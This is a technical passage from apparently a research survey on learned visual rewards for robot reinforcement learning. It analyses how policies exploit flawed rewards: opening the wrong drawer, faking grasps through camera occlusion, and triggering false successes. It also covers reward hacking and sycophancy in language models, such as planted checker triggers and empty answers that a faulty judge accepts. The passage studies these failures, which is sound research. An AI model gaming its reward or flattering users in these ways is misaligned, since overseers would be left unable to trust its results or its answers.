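so the policy in effect earns a small payment for every step it spends at high progress. Suppose a robot has a plug nearly inserted, at an estimated progress of 0.9. If it waits there indefinitely, the bracket multiplied by (1 − γ) comes to 0.9. If it pushes the plug in and holds it there, the same product is almost 1, but if it drops the plug for good, the product falls to about 0. With the plain change as the only reward, trying is worthwhile only if the risk of dropping the plug is below about 10%. The potential-based version removes the payment for waiting and leaves the success reward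 to decide.

This helps to explain why two teams can get very different results from equally accurate reward models. In the same experiments, success fell from 85.0% to 63.2% when the model was not fine-tuned on one demonstration of each task.

### Against dense hand-written rewards

Direct comparisons between learned rewards and dense hand-written ones are rarer. Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, makes them easy to run because it provides a dense hand-written reward for every task, but researchers don't always use that reward as a baseline. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) learns a reward by putting video frames in order, and adds a classifier that penalizes images unlike the demonstrations. The paper compares this method with other ways of imitating videos on eight Meta-World tasks, and uses the hand-written reward only to score the resulting policies.

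Yang and colleagues' method was clearly ahead on four tasks, including using a hammer and opening a drawer, but behind the best alternative on door opening and pushing. A score on a dense reward is weaker evidence than a success rate, because a policy can collect much of the reward without finishing the task. On a real arm, the method learned to open a drawer in 6,079 steps, while GAIL, an older method that rewards the robot only for resembling the demonstrations, failed. GAIL also left 60% of the objects behind on a sweeping task that the new method completed. Yang and colleagues chose some of the six real tasks because rewards for them would be awkward to write by hand, so they could not compare against a hand-engineered reward on every task.

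*MVR* (2026) does compare its reward with the dense rewards. It uses a vision-language model to compute a score from video and adds that score to the task's own reward. In one experiment, the researchers removed Meta-World's dense terms and kept its success signal and the video score. Average success across the tasks was about the same as with the dense reward alone, but individual tasks differed widely.

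| Task | Dense reward | Dense reward plus video score | Success signal plus video score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hammer | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Push past a wall | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Close a faucet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Push back | 60% | 50% | 0% |

On the hammer task, removing the hand-written terms from a reward that included the video score raised success from 20% to 90%. Those terms most likely led the policy to a partial solution, much as an early version of the Lego reward led a robot to hold its brick without stacking it. On the push-back task, the formula contained guidance that the video score could not replace.

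Results also varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. For the hammer task, the dense reward's success rate had a standard deviation of 40 points over five runs, the same spread as if one run solved the task every time and the other four never did. With so few runs, a ranking of two rewards on a single task can easily change.

*MARVL* (2026) uses a vision-language model to guide the robot stage by stage. It reports that its policies matched those trained on Meta-World's dense reward at pressing a button and closing a window. They did better at pushing and at opening a door, where the robot has to explore more before it makes any progress.

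*Large Reward Models* started from a policy that already succeeded 55.6% of the time in simulation. Further training raised this to 60.7% with the simulator's own reward and to 58.9% with the paper's learned progress model, about two thirds of the gain. Even the simulator's own reward added only five points, and each figure was uncertain by two to three points, so the difference between the two rewards could be noise. The results also suggest that combining rewards is risky, since adding the contrastive, progress and completion rewards together gave 55.3%, lower than using any one of them alone.

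Matching a benchmark's dense reward is also a modest achievement, because such rewards are often poor. Reward code written by language models beat *ManiSkill*'s human-written rewards, and on the NIST assembly board a shared policy did far better with a reward for success alone and well-chosen starting states than with shaping terms. None of the learned visual rewards above was compared with a baseline that strong. A fair comparison would use the best current hand-engineered method, including a collection of partly finished starting states. In simulation that method takes almost no compute per step, so a learned reward would have to perform clearly better to justify its compute.

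### How much true success signal was left

Many of these comparisons measured what a learned reward adds to a true success signal. HOLD, the success-signal version of *MVR*, and *RARM* all did this. *RARM* trained policies for a million steps on four Meta-World tasks and five LIBERO tasks, and gave them the true success signal alongside every learned reward it compared.

The success signal matters a great deal. HOLD's pushing policy ignored the puck without it, and a policy that fools the visual score still misses the reward for finishing the task when the signal is included. A robot outside the simulator would need a sensor or a person to supply that signal, a requirement that a learned reward is supposed to remove.

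The balance between the two parts of the reward also matters. When Alakuijala and colleagues made the learned part of HOLD's reward 4.5 times as large, the pushing policy improved fastest at first, but its performance later dipped as it appeared to favor the distance score over finishing the task.

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a stricter control. Its baseline keeps the sparse reward and a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations and drops only the learned reward, so any improvement over that baseline must come from the learned reward. In a comparison with the sparse reward alone, some of the improvement could come from the exploration bonus.

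The experiments also required hand-tuning. For pushing or pulling a cube, the learned reward has a weight of 0.05 and the exploration bonus 0.95. For poking a cube, the weights are reversed. Someone has to choose these weights for each task, just as engineers do for a hand-engineered reward, and a user with a new task would not know in advance which weights to use.

A learned reward can also have an advantage if it trained on data from the benchmark. *ARS* (2026) found that Robometer had trained on *ManiSkill* data, through a set of simulated failures, but found no sign of such training for several other reward models, including those from *Large Reward Models*. Robometer may not have seen the test recordings, but a good result for it on *ManiSkill* is still weaker evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar robot than the same result from a model that had never trained on those scenes.

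### Head starts and short practice

Most of the experiments without a true success signal gave the policy a head start. The 2016 arm could already open its door one time in ten, and the policies in the RoboReward and Robometer trials had trained on large collections of demonstrations. Both of those trials used DSRL, an algorithm that leaves the pretrained policy unchanged and learns to choose the normally random input from which the policy generates each movement. The robot's behavior therefore stays close to the demonstrations, which makes learning fast and keeps the robot away from many of the strange states in which a reward model is likely to be wrong.

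The policies trained from scratch, such as HOLD's, spent much longer in simulation and usually received a true success signal along with the learned reward. Rank2Reward is an exception, but its reward was not frozen because its classifier kept training on the policy's own attempts. XIRL trained policies from scratch on a frozen visual reward alone, but on fairly simple pushing and sweeping tasks.

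Policies trained on real robots had little practice. RoboReward's may have made fewer than 100 attempts, if most of those ran to the 70-step limit, and Robo-Dopamine's made a few hundred at most before reaching most of their final success. The drawer policies in Luo and colleagues' simulated experiments make 5,040 attempts per run. That gives an algorithm far more opportunity to find and exploit a flaw in the reward, so a reward that is good enough for the first hundred attempts can still fail later.

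During training, Robometer's output determined when an attempt ended or moved to the next stage, and Robo-Dopamine's model determined whether an attempt counted as complete. But both papers measured success on the actual task in their final tests, so a policy that had only learned to score well with the model would have done badly. The high final success rates are therefore good evidence that these rewards held up for that amount of training, on those tasks and from those starting policies. Training longer on a frozen reward, without a success signal to correct it, gives the policy much more opportunity to exploit errors in the embedding.

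## How a policy exploits an imperfect embedding

A frozen reward network gives the same image the same score every time, so if it overrates a particular failure on the first attempt, it will still overrate it on the thousandth. Random errors do less harm. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers in language model training and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger can stall it or make performance collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start.

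For an embedding-distance reward, a repeatable false positive is a failure whose image lands close to the goal.

### Two outcomes at nearly the same point

An embedding is useful because it discards information. The encoder that Zakka and colleagues trained reduces a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, to 32 numbers, so many different images must map to nearly the same point. This is desirable when two images differ only in lighting, but not when one shows an open drawer and the other a shut one. The training loss determines which differences the embedding keeps, and it depends only on how well the encoder orders the frames of the demonstration videos.

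A network can match frames across demonstrations by the gripper's position as well as by the drawer's. In every demonstration of opening a drawer, the gripper moves to the handle and then backward. A network that encoded only the gripper's position would have a cycle-consistency loss close to zero, yet it would give the highest reward to an arm that made the pulling motion in front of a shut drawer. The problem doesn't show up in the demonstrations, because the drawer follows the gripper in all of them. This may be why HOLD's pushing policy matched the arm's position in the goal image and ignored the puck.

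The embedding can lose information about other objects in the same way. If the upper drawer never moved in the demonstrations, the network didn't have to learn to distinguish it from the middle one. In the toy example, pulling out the upper drawer gives the embedding (3, 3, 2). Under Zakka and colleagues' formula with κ = 25, the reward for this state is −0.08, compared with −0.2 for the half-open middle drawer and 0 for the goal.

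A policy can earn more from the wrong task than from the requested one, even when a success at the requested task scores higher, if the wrong task is easier. Suppose the robot receives the reward once, for the final image. Pulling out the upper drawer is easy and earns −0.08 every time. The requested task requires hooking the middle handle, which is harder. Success earns 0 and leaving the drawer shut earns −1, so a policy that succeeds half the time averages −0.5. The requested task earns more on average only if the policy succeeds in more than 92% of attempts.

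Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an evaluator that compresses a complex goal into one number gives different behaviors the same score. The reward can't distinguish the intended behavior from others with that score, so optimization tends to settle on whichever is easiest to produce. Their survey is mostly about language models, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on the kind of model.

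### Images that no demonstration contains

During practice, the robot encounters situations that the demonstrator never did, and the network still scores them. The training losses constrain only the frames of the training videos, so they don't ensure that unfamiliar images are embedded far from the goal and score low.

Zakka and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstrations contain only successes, so the encoder has to generalize to whatever else the robot does. They plotted the learned reward for a few failed attempts and found that it followed the true reward closely. This is encouraging, but a few failures chosen by researchers differ from those a policy finds by maximizing the learned reward. Wang and colleagues write that strong optimization moves a policy toward regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

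The number of attempts also affects how much the network overrates the highest-scoring one. Suppose ten attempts are equally bad, and the network's score for each is off by an amount that varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring attempt is overrated by about 0.15 on average. With 5,000 such attempts and an equally accurate network, the average rises to about 0.37. The drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues use 5,040 attempts per run. The calculation is simplified, since real attempts are not equally bad and similar images have similar errors. But because the network is frozen, the policy can return to an overrated image and search around it for one that scores even higher.

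Large general models have the same gap in their training data. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, analyzed three leading reward models for robots and found that they systematically over-reward behavior that human evaluators would penalize, including unsafe interactions, poor execution and shortcuts that satisfy the task only superficially. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy attribute this to a shortage of recorded failures, which are costly to collect and which robotics datasets often filter out or withhold. Even Liang and colleagues, who trained Robometer on many failures, expect it to misjudge some rare or task-specific ones.

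### What one camera can't show

Sometimes the image lacks information that separates success from failure. In the simplest camera model, a point X meters to the side, Y meters up and Z meters in front of the lens appears in the picture at (X/Z, Y/Z). Consider a cube at (0.20, 0.10, 1.0) and a gripper at (0.10, 0.05, 0.5). Both appear at (0.2, 0.1), although the gripper is half a meter closer to the camera. The main remaining clue is that the gripper looks twice as large as it would beside the cube.

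In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot to grasp objects, using a reward learned from human judgments. From time to time, a person watched two short clips of the robot and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), who collected 26 cases of unexpected machine behavior in *AI Finds A Way*, point out that the judges saw the scene from only one perspective.

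Unlike a frozen embedding distance, this reward kept changing as people judged the policy's new behavior. The fake grasp still survived because those judgments came from the same flat picture. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that adding thick white lines to the scene solved the problem by making depth easier to judge.

In 2025, students at Stanford measured the same weakness in Gemma-3, an open vision-language model from Google. They had it score images of a simulated arm that had to bring its gripper to a red target. The correlation between the score and the gripper's closeness to the target was 0.6 when the gripper was displaced only parallel to the image plane. It fell to −0.2 when the gripper was displaced only toward or away from the camera, so the score was no guide to distance in that direction.

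The students then trained a policy on this score and tested it on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor that ran from the camera through the target. The gripper ended within 5 cm of the target, the threshold for success, in only 7% of attempts.

As a partial fix, they scored half of the parallel simulations from the front and half from the side. A gripper far from the target can line up with it in one view, but not in both. Success rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended within 12 cm of the target. The bias along the camera's axis disappeared, but about half of the attempts still stopped between 5 and 12 cm away. Some of the remaining failures may come from a score too coarse to distinguish those distances.

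This evidence comes from one simple task, on which a run took about 35 hours, and the students didn't train a policy on an embedding-distance reward in this test. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on the type of network, because an embedding computed from a single image can't reliably contain a distance that the image doesn't show.

### Fifty steps near the goal

A policy can also exploit a reward that ranks the final images correctly. Zakka and colleagues' reward is the negative squared distance to the goal, divided by κ, and the robot receives it at every step. The total reward therefore depends on how long the robot spends at each distance as well as where it ends up.

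Suppose a rollout in the toy drawer task lasts 50 steps. One policy hooks the handle and fully opens the middle drawer in 30 steps, averaging a reward of −0.6 per step, and then receives 0 per step. Another knocks the same drawer half open in 10 steps, also averaging −0.6, and then receives −0.2 per step. A third pulls out the upper drawer in 10 steps and then receives −0.08 per step.

| Policy | Reward while moving | Reward for the rest of 50 steps | Total over 50 steps | Total over 100 steps |
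| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the middle drawer fully | 30 × −0.6 = −18 | 20 × 0 = 0 | −18 | −18 |
| Leaves the middle drawer half open | 10 × −0.6 = −6 | 40 × −0.2 = −8 | −14 | −24 |
| Pulls out the upper drawer | 10 × −0.6 = −6 | 40 × −0.08 = −3.2 | −9.2 | −13.2 |

Over 50 steps, a policy that leaves the drawer half open earns a total reward of −14, while one that opens it fully earns −18, even though the half-open drawer scores worse in the final image. The first policy moves for 20 fewer steps, which avoids a loss of 12. After it stops, it loses 0.2 per step, so its advantage is gone 60 steps later, at step 70 of the rollout. In a 100-step rollout, opening the drawer fully earns more.

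Longer rollouts don't reliably fix this, however. The upper drawer is closer to the goal in the embedding, so pulling it out earns more total reward until step 160. Discounting also works against finishing the task, because it shrinks the later rewards that finishing brings. With a discount factor below about 0.98, leaving the drawer half open earns more than opening it fully, however long the rollout lasts. When Liang and colleagues trained policies on a fixed set of recorded attempts, they got their best results from Robometer at a factor of 0.9, where a reward 22 steps away counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one. Learning only from those recordings limited how far the policies could pursue a shortcut.

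The engineer can instead reward the change in distance, as VIP does. Here, the reward at each step is the reduction in the scaled squared distance, which is 1 at the start. Without discounting, the rewards add up to 1 for the fully open drawer, 0.8 for the half-open one and 0.92 for the upper drawer, whether the rollout lasts 50 steps or 5,000. Waiting near the goal adds no reward, so finishing the task gives the highest total.

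Discounting also weakens this remedy, because earlier gains count for more. In the 50-step example, opening the drawer fully still gives a higher return than leaving it half open at a discount factor of 0.99, but a lower one at 0.95. This fits Ma and colleagues' result that, under discounting, the best policy is the same whether the reward is the distance or the change in distance.

Changing when the robot receives its reward doesn't help if the network gives a failure exactly the same embedding as the goal. If pulling out the upper drawer produced (4, 3, 1), it would earn the full reward of 1, and earn it 20 steps earlier than the requested task.

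A policy can also exploit the sign of the reward. Zakka and colleagues' reward is never positive, so every step spent away from the goal lowers the total. If the simulator ends a rollout when the arm hits a safety limit, a policy that hits the limit after five steps at −1 each totals −5, which is higher than the total for any of the three drawer policies. If the reward were always positive and reaching the goal ended the rollout, the policy would get a higher total by hovering just short of the goal.

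Liang and colleagues dealt with hovering by subtracting 1 at every step until success and adding Robometer's score, which lies between 0 and 1. A robot that waits at a score of 0.9 then loses 0.1 per step, so it gains by finishing. But the model must then recognize success correctly, because a false success also ends the losses.

### Forty-five false successes

Liang and colleagues ran real-robot trials in which the arm had to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table, and the reward model also decided when an attempt had succeeded. RoboReward ended an attempt when it graded it 5 out of 5, and Robometer did so when it estimated a probability of success above 0.6. Otherwise the attempt ended after 240 steps. They then compared the successes each model reported with what the robot had done.

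| Reward model | Correct successes | False successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

About 88% of RoboReward's reported successes were failures. Many came from attempts in which the robot handled something other than the bowl. The per-step penalty encouraged this mistake because the training algorithm compares attempts only by their total reward. If the model's score averages 0.5, an attempt that runs to the 240-step limit loses about 120, while one that ends after 60 steps because the robot picked up the wrong object loses about 30.

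The corn task had a similar flaw. The pretrained policy often dropped the corn near the pot instead of in it, and RoboReward often scored this 5 out of 5, which advanced the robot to the lid stage. Before the model's score was added, the reward was −2 per step in the first stage and −1 in the second, so reaching the lid stage always increased the reward. After training on RoboReward's scores, the policy often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack.

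False positives are especially harmful when success is rare. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts. If the reward model misses 10% of successes, it rewards 45 attempts, all successful. If it instead recognizes every success but also accepts 10% of failures, it rewards 50 successes and 95 failures, so about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures.

In experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards, false positives did more harm than missing rewards. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) flipped rewards at random while training policies to reach goals. It reports that performance dropped sharply as false positives increased, while false negatives did much less harm. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) simulated flawed reward models in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agents that received false positives for following instructions learned more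 slowly than agents that got no reward for following instructions.

The bowl result needs some caution because Liang and colleagues built one of the two models, and RoboReward was trained to grade whole attempts, not to detect the moment of success. Frequent checking also makes a false success more likely. If a model has a 1% chance of one at each check, and the errors are independent, 30 checks give a 26% chance of at least one. The policy trained with RoboReward still improved, probably because the pretrained policy that the algorithm steered kept making some correct attempts. Robometer gave no false successes on the bowl task, but it rewarded the wrong drawer in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

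### Whether the policy can reach the flaw

Every reward model makes mistakes, but supporters of learned rewards can argue that a mistake matters only if the policy can reach it. An image of a shut drawer that wrongly scores highly does no harm if the arm cannot produce it. A pretrained policy that stays close to its demonstrations may never encounter the mistake.

Evidence from language models supports part of this reply. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled experiments on arithmetic tasks in which researchers planted false positives in the checker. When the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python", the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", the share stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the policy gained too little from it. The loss depended on the trigger's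 advantage multiplied by how often the policy produced it before training.

This may also explain the Stanford students' partial fix. Once half of the simulations used the side view, lining up the gripper with the front camera produced a misleadingly high reward only about half the time, and approaching the target became the better strategy.

How often a behavior appears also affects whether a policy discovers it. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 produces a false positive at the start of training. The chance of at least one false positive is about 10% in 100 attempts on a real robot, and over 99% in the 5,040 attempts of one simulated drawer run.

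Chance also affects the outcome when the amount of training is the same. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which ten training runs used the same faulty judge for math problems. Five collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted, and the behavior became fixed within about 170 training steps. A researcher who did only one run would have had an even chance of missing the flaw.

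Whether a policy exploits a flawed reward also depends on the environment. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. They suggest that it would probably not have learned to do this if the targets had been laid out differently. Likewise, a reward that confuses two drawers is harmless on a cabinet with one drawer, and testing it there would not reveal the confusion.

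A flaw in an embedding-distance reward can be easier for a policy to reach than a planted trigger word is for a language model. The language model gets no reward from the trigger until it produces the whole trigger, while an embedding-distance reward can increase with each small movement toward a false goal, so the policy doesn't need to stumble on the complete failure. This gradual increase makes embedding-distance rewards fast to learn from, but it also leads the policy toward their errors.

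Luo and colleagues offer a way to estimate the risk of exploitation before reinforcement learning begins. Under gentle optimization, a type of outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Researchers can check this by scoring the initial policy's attempts. The estimate is only approximate when training adjusts the whole policy, because fine-tuning also creates behavior that the initial policy never showed.

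## Whether accuracy on recorded videos shows that a reward is safe to optimize

Researchers usually trust a learned reward once it does well in the accuracy test on recorded rollouts and the policy's true success rate rises during training. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues showed that a reward can pass both checks while the policy learns to open the wrong drawer more often.

### The evidence for the usual checks

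The best support for testing on recordings comes from *RoboReward*, which compares a base reward model with several versions saved while training it on simulated rollouts. The paper measures each version's average grading error on rollouts outside its training set, then uses each version to train policies for three tasks. The more accurate versions produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Liang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the LIBERO benchmark. Three versions of their model scored 0.63, 0.74 and 0.92 for ranking attempts by quality, and the version that ranked best also trained policies fastest.

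Both experiments compare stronger and weaker versions of the same model. A version that is worse at nearly everything should train worse policies, but that comparison doesn't show whether an accurate model has a particular error that training will magnify. Both teams also judged the policies by success rate alone, so all failures counted the same.

Measuring success during training catches the most obvious reward hacking. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy only on the scores of a general vision-language model. On a nut-assembly task, the predicted reward rose during training while the policy never succeeded, so anyone tracking true success would have stopped the run.

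### A better policy that opens the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues looked for a failure that success rates don't show. They used the simulator's record of object positions to sort the drawer rollouts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. A rollout counts as a wrong-object failure only if it fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open. In most of the other failures, the robot makes little progress.

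The robot runs a diffusion policy, which produces each movement by refining random noise in several steps. Training adjusts all 252 million parameters of the refining network over 40 rounds of 126 rollouts. The reward at the end of each rollout is Robometer's estimated probability of success. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training from the same starting policy with the drawer's measured completion as the reward. They tested every policy on the same 512 random seeds.

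The main starting policy learned from 167 demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and had wrong-object failures in another 14.1%. A second starting policy, tested on a different cabinet layout, had already trained on both RoboReward-8B and Robometer. It succeeded in 23.0% of rollouts and had wrong-object failures in 16.6%. The table gives the changes in percentage points, each uncertain by three to five points.

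| Starting policy | Reward | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | Measured completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Demonstrations only | Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Demonstrations only | RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Demonstrations only | Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Previously trained on learned rewards | Measured completion, paid step by step | +13.3 | −1.6 |
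| Previously trained on learned rewards | Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |

The difference between the two rewards is unlikely to be chance. In five runs per reward from the main starting policy, wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points with Robometer and changed by −0.4 to 4.1 points with completion. The team then repeated the experiment on another machine with three more runs per reward. Across all 16 runs, wrong-object failures rose more in every Robometer run than in any completion run. If the reward made no difference, a split this clean would occur about once in 6,400 tries.

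Liang and colleagues' published recipe for the bowl task combines a per-step penalty with a success threshold of 0.6. Luo and colleagues applied the threshold to several thousand drawer rollouts from a related experiment. It accepted 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures. It accepted the failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with 295 for successes, so opening the wrong drawer also reduced the policy's total per-step penalty.

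The team compared each seed before and after Robometer training, which started from the previously trained policy, to find out where the new wrong-object failures came from. Over five runs and 2,560 pairs of rollouts, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The policy had mostly stopped fumbling and now opened drawers, including the wrong one. Training on measured completion removed about as many of the other failures, but turned them into successes.

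Success rose, and those 189 attempts might have failed anyway. But a robot that acts confidently on the wrong object can do damage that a robot fumbling in front of a cabinet doesn't, and the success rate counts both as failures. It also counts any rollout that opens both drawers as a full success. The share of all rollouts that pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm, whatever happened to the middle one, rose by 15.7 points under Robometer and 5.0 under completion.

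### Trials on a real cabinet

Luo and colleagues then ran seven of the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training, in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. The seven were the main starting policy, three policies trained on Robometer and three trained on completion. Each group made 120 attempts, in random order within each round. On hardware, an attempt succeeded if the arm opened the middle drawer at least 6 cm.

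| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on measured completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The policies trained on Robometer committed 29 wrong-object failures and those trained on completion committed 12, a difference of 14.2 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 25). The team had chosen this comparison before the first trial. Success rates differed by only 2.5 points, well within the noise. An engineer who counted only successes would have seen an improvement from 10.8% to 17.5% and had no reason to suspect the reward.

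An earlier hardware test, with 40 attempts for each of three policies, moved in the same direction but was too small to settle anything.

### How one accuracy figure hides the flaw

The usual accuracy figure for a reward model is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC on the main starting policy's 512 rollouts was 0.850, a score most people would accept.

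Those rollouts contain 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Against the other failures alone, Robometer's AUROC was 0.914. Against wrong-object failures, it was 0.539, hardly better than a coin toss. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by how many failures of each kind there are:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Wrong-object failures are 17% of all failures, so they have little effect on the overall AUROC. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success.

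Something close to this happened with the previously trained policy. Across 20,992 rollouts from that policy and its descendants, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372, so a wrong-object failure usually scored higher than a success. The overall AUROC was still 0.813. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts, the robot opened the wrong drawer.

To find the cause, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every kind of rollout scored below 0.02, so the instruction clearly affects the score. With "open the top drawer", rollouts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75 and rollouts that opened the top one averaged 0.60, when the top drawer should have scored higher. Robometer's score depends on whether the robot is opening a drawer and hardly at all on which one. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer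 higher, but by a smaller margin.

Robometer outperformed competing methods when Liang and colleagues paired videos of successful attempts with instructions for other tasks, but that test mostly resembles the cup question.

Averages also hide differences between tasks. Tian and colleagues took real robot attempts that people had scored from 0 to 100 and checked how often three reward models, including Robo-Dopamine, ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the human scores. The order matched for 72% to 77% of pairs on picking up and placing objects, but only in the low or mid 60s on pouring and on turning objects to a new position. On using tools it matched for 52% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. In one of their own videos, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid without hitting a nearby bowl, and all three models' scores kept rising when the lid hit the bowl.

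### Why low error isn't enough in theory

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for learned rewards in general, low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the gap between the true reward of the best possible policy and that of the trained policy.

A reward model can be accurate on recorded videos and still be unsafe to optimize. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and a model scores 990 of 1,000 recorded rollouts exactly right but gives a reward of 1 to the other ten, all failures that should score 0. Its average error is 0.01. A policy that learns to produce only rollouts like those ten earns the maximum reward and never succeeds, so its regret is as large as possible.

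Accuracy doesn't guarantee fast learning either. For language models, accuracy is usually measured as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly. For example, a reward that gives 0.500 to every failure and 0.501 to every success ranks every success above every failure, but the policy has almost no difference to learn from. Rescaling the scores would fix this case, but it wouldn't help if the reward gave widely spread scores to rare outcomes and nearly identical scores to the ones the policy usually produces.

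Training time depends on the variance of the reward over the current policy's own outputs. Razin and colleagues derived a lower bound on training time that scales as this variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times longer. Because the variance depends on the policy, a reward model that trains one language model well can train another poorly, and a test on a fixed collection of recordings can't show this.

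### Which failures grow

Luo and colleagues explain the drawer results with a known formula for training that rewards high scores and penalizes moving away from the starting policy. Suppose rollouts fall into a few outcomes. Outcome i makes up a share qᵢ of the starting policy's rollouts and earns the score rᵢ. Training chooses new shares pᵢ to maximize

Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the shares don't change and grows as they do. The constant β sets how heavily changes are penalized.

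The new shares have to add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little share from one outcome to another can't raise the total, so the derivative with respect to pᵢ must have the same value, c, for every outcome:

rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − β = c

Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = qᵢ · e^(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. This is called an exponential tilt. Each outcome keeps its old share, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The tilt strength is 1/β, so a lower price for change means a stronger tilt.

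The main starting policy's rollouts make a good example. Robometer gave its successes 0.64 on average, its wrong-object failures 0.61 and all of its rollouts together 0.32, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. Using one score per outcome and a tilt strength of 1:

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | Share × e^score | New share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 0.326 | 23.2% |
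| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 0.260 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 0.822 | 58.4% |

Dividing each entry in the third column of results by the column's total, 1.408, gives the new shares. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures grow, and the share of low-scoring fumbles shrinks.

Under a weak tilt, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over all rollouts, which is 0.32 here. Wrong-object failures score well above that, so they become more common even though successes score slightly higher. They rise to about 37% of rollouts at a tilt strength of 9, then decline as the higher-scoring successes replace them, but they don't fall below their starting share until the strength passes 54.

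Real scores vary within each outcome, so the team also weighted all 512 rollouts by their own scores, choosing the tilt strength that matched the rise in Robometer's score during training. The calculated rises were 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the measured rises over all eight Robometer runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The calculated rises may be smaller because the formula can't include new behavior that emerged in training.

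The same arithmetic applies to language models. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied answers that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, these answers become more common if they earn more reward on average than answers that correct the user. The change is also proportional to the share of answers that agree multiplied by the share that don't, so a behavior the model almost never shows grows slowly at first.

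Shapira and colleagues also warn that under strong optimization, a few extremely high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose 10% of rollouts fail in a certain way. Nine in ten of these failures score 0 and the rest score 1, averaging 0.1, while all other rollouts score 0.3. A weak tilt toward higher scores makes this failure less common, but a tilt strength of 3 raises it to 11.6% of rollouts, and a strength of 5 raises it to 28%.

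### Predictions made before training

A forecast is stronger evidence than an explanation that fits existing results. Luo and colleagues made forecasts on a stacking task, in which the robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or nearly the same red. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy.

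This policy chose a cube mainly by its position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first of the two positions, and 78% did after the researchers swapped the cubes. A wrong stack therefore takes the place of a correct one, so its score should be compared with the scores of stacks that use the cube in the other position, rather than with the average over all rollouts.

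Robometer gave higher rewards when the robot stacked the cube from the second position, whether or not that cube was the target. With the target in the first position, correct stacks averaged 0.55 and stacks of the near-red decoy averaged 0.67, so the team predicted that training would increase wrong stacks. With the cubes swapped, correct stacks averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.52, and the team predicted no increase. In a third setup, the target was first and the decoy was either near-red or blue. Blue decoys earned 0.17 or less, so stacks from the first position earned more overall, and the team again predicted no increase.

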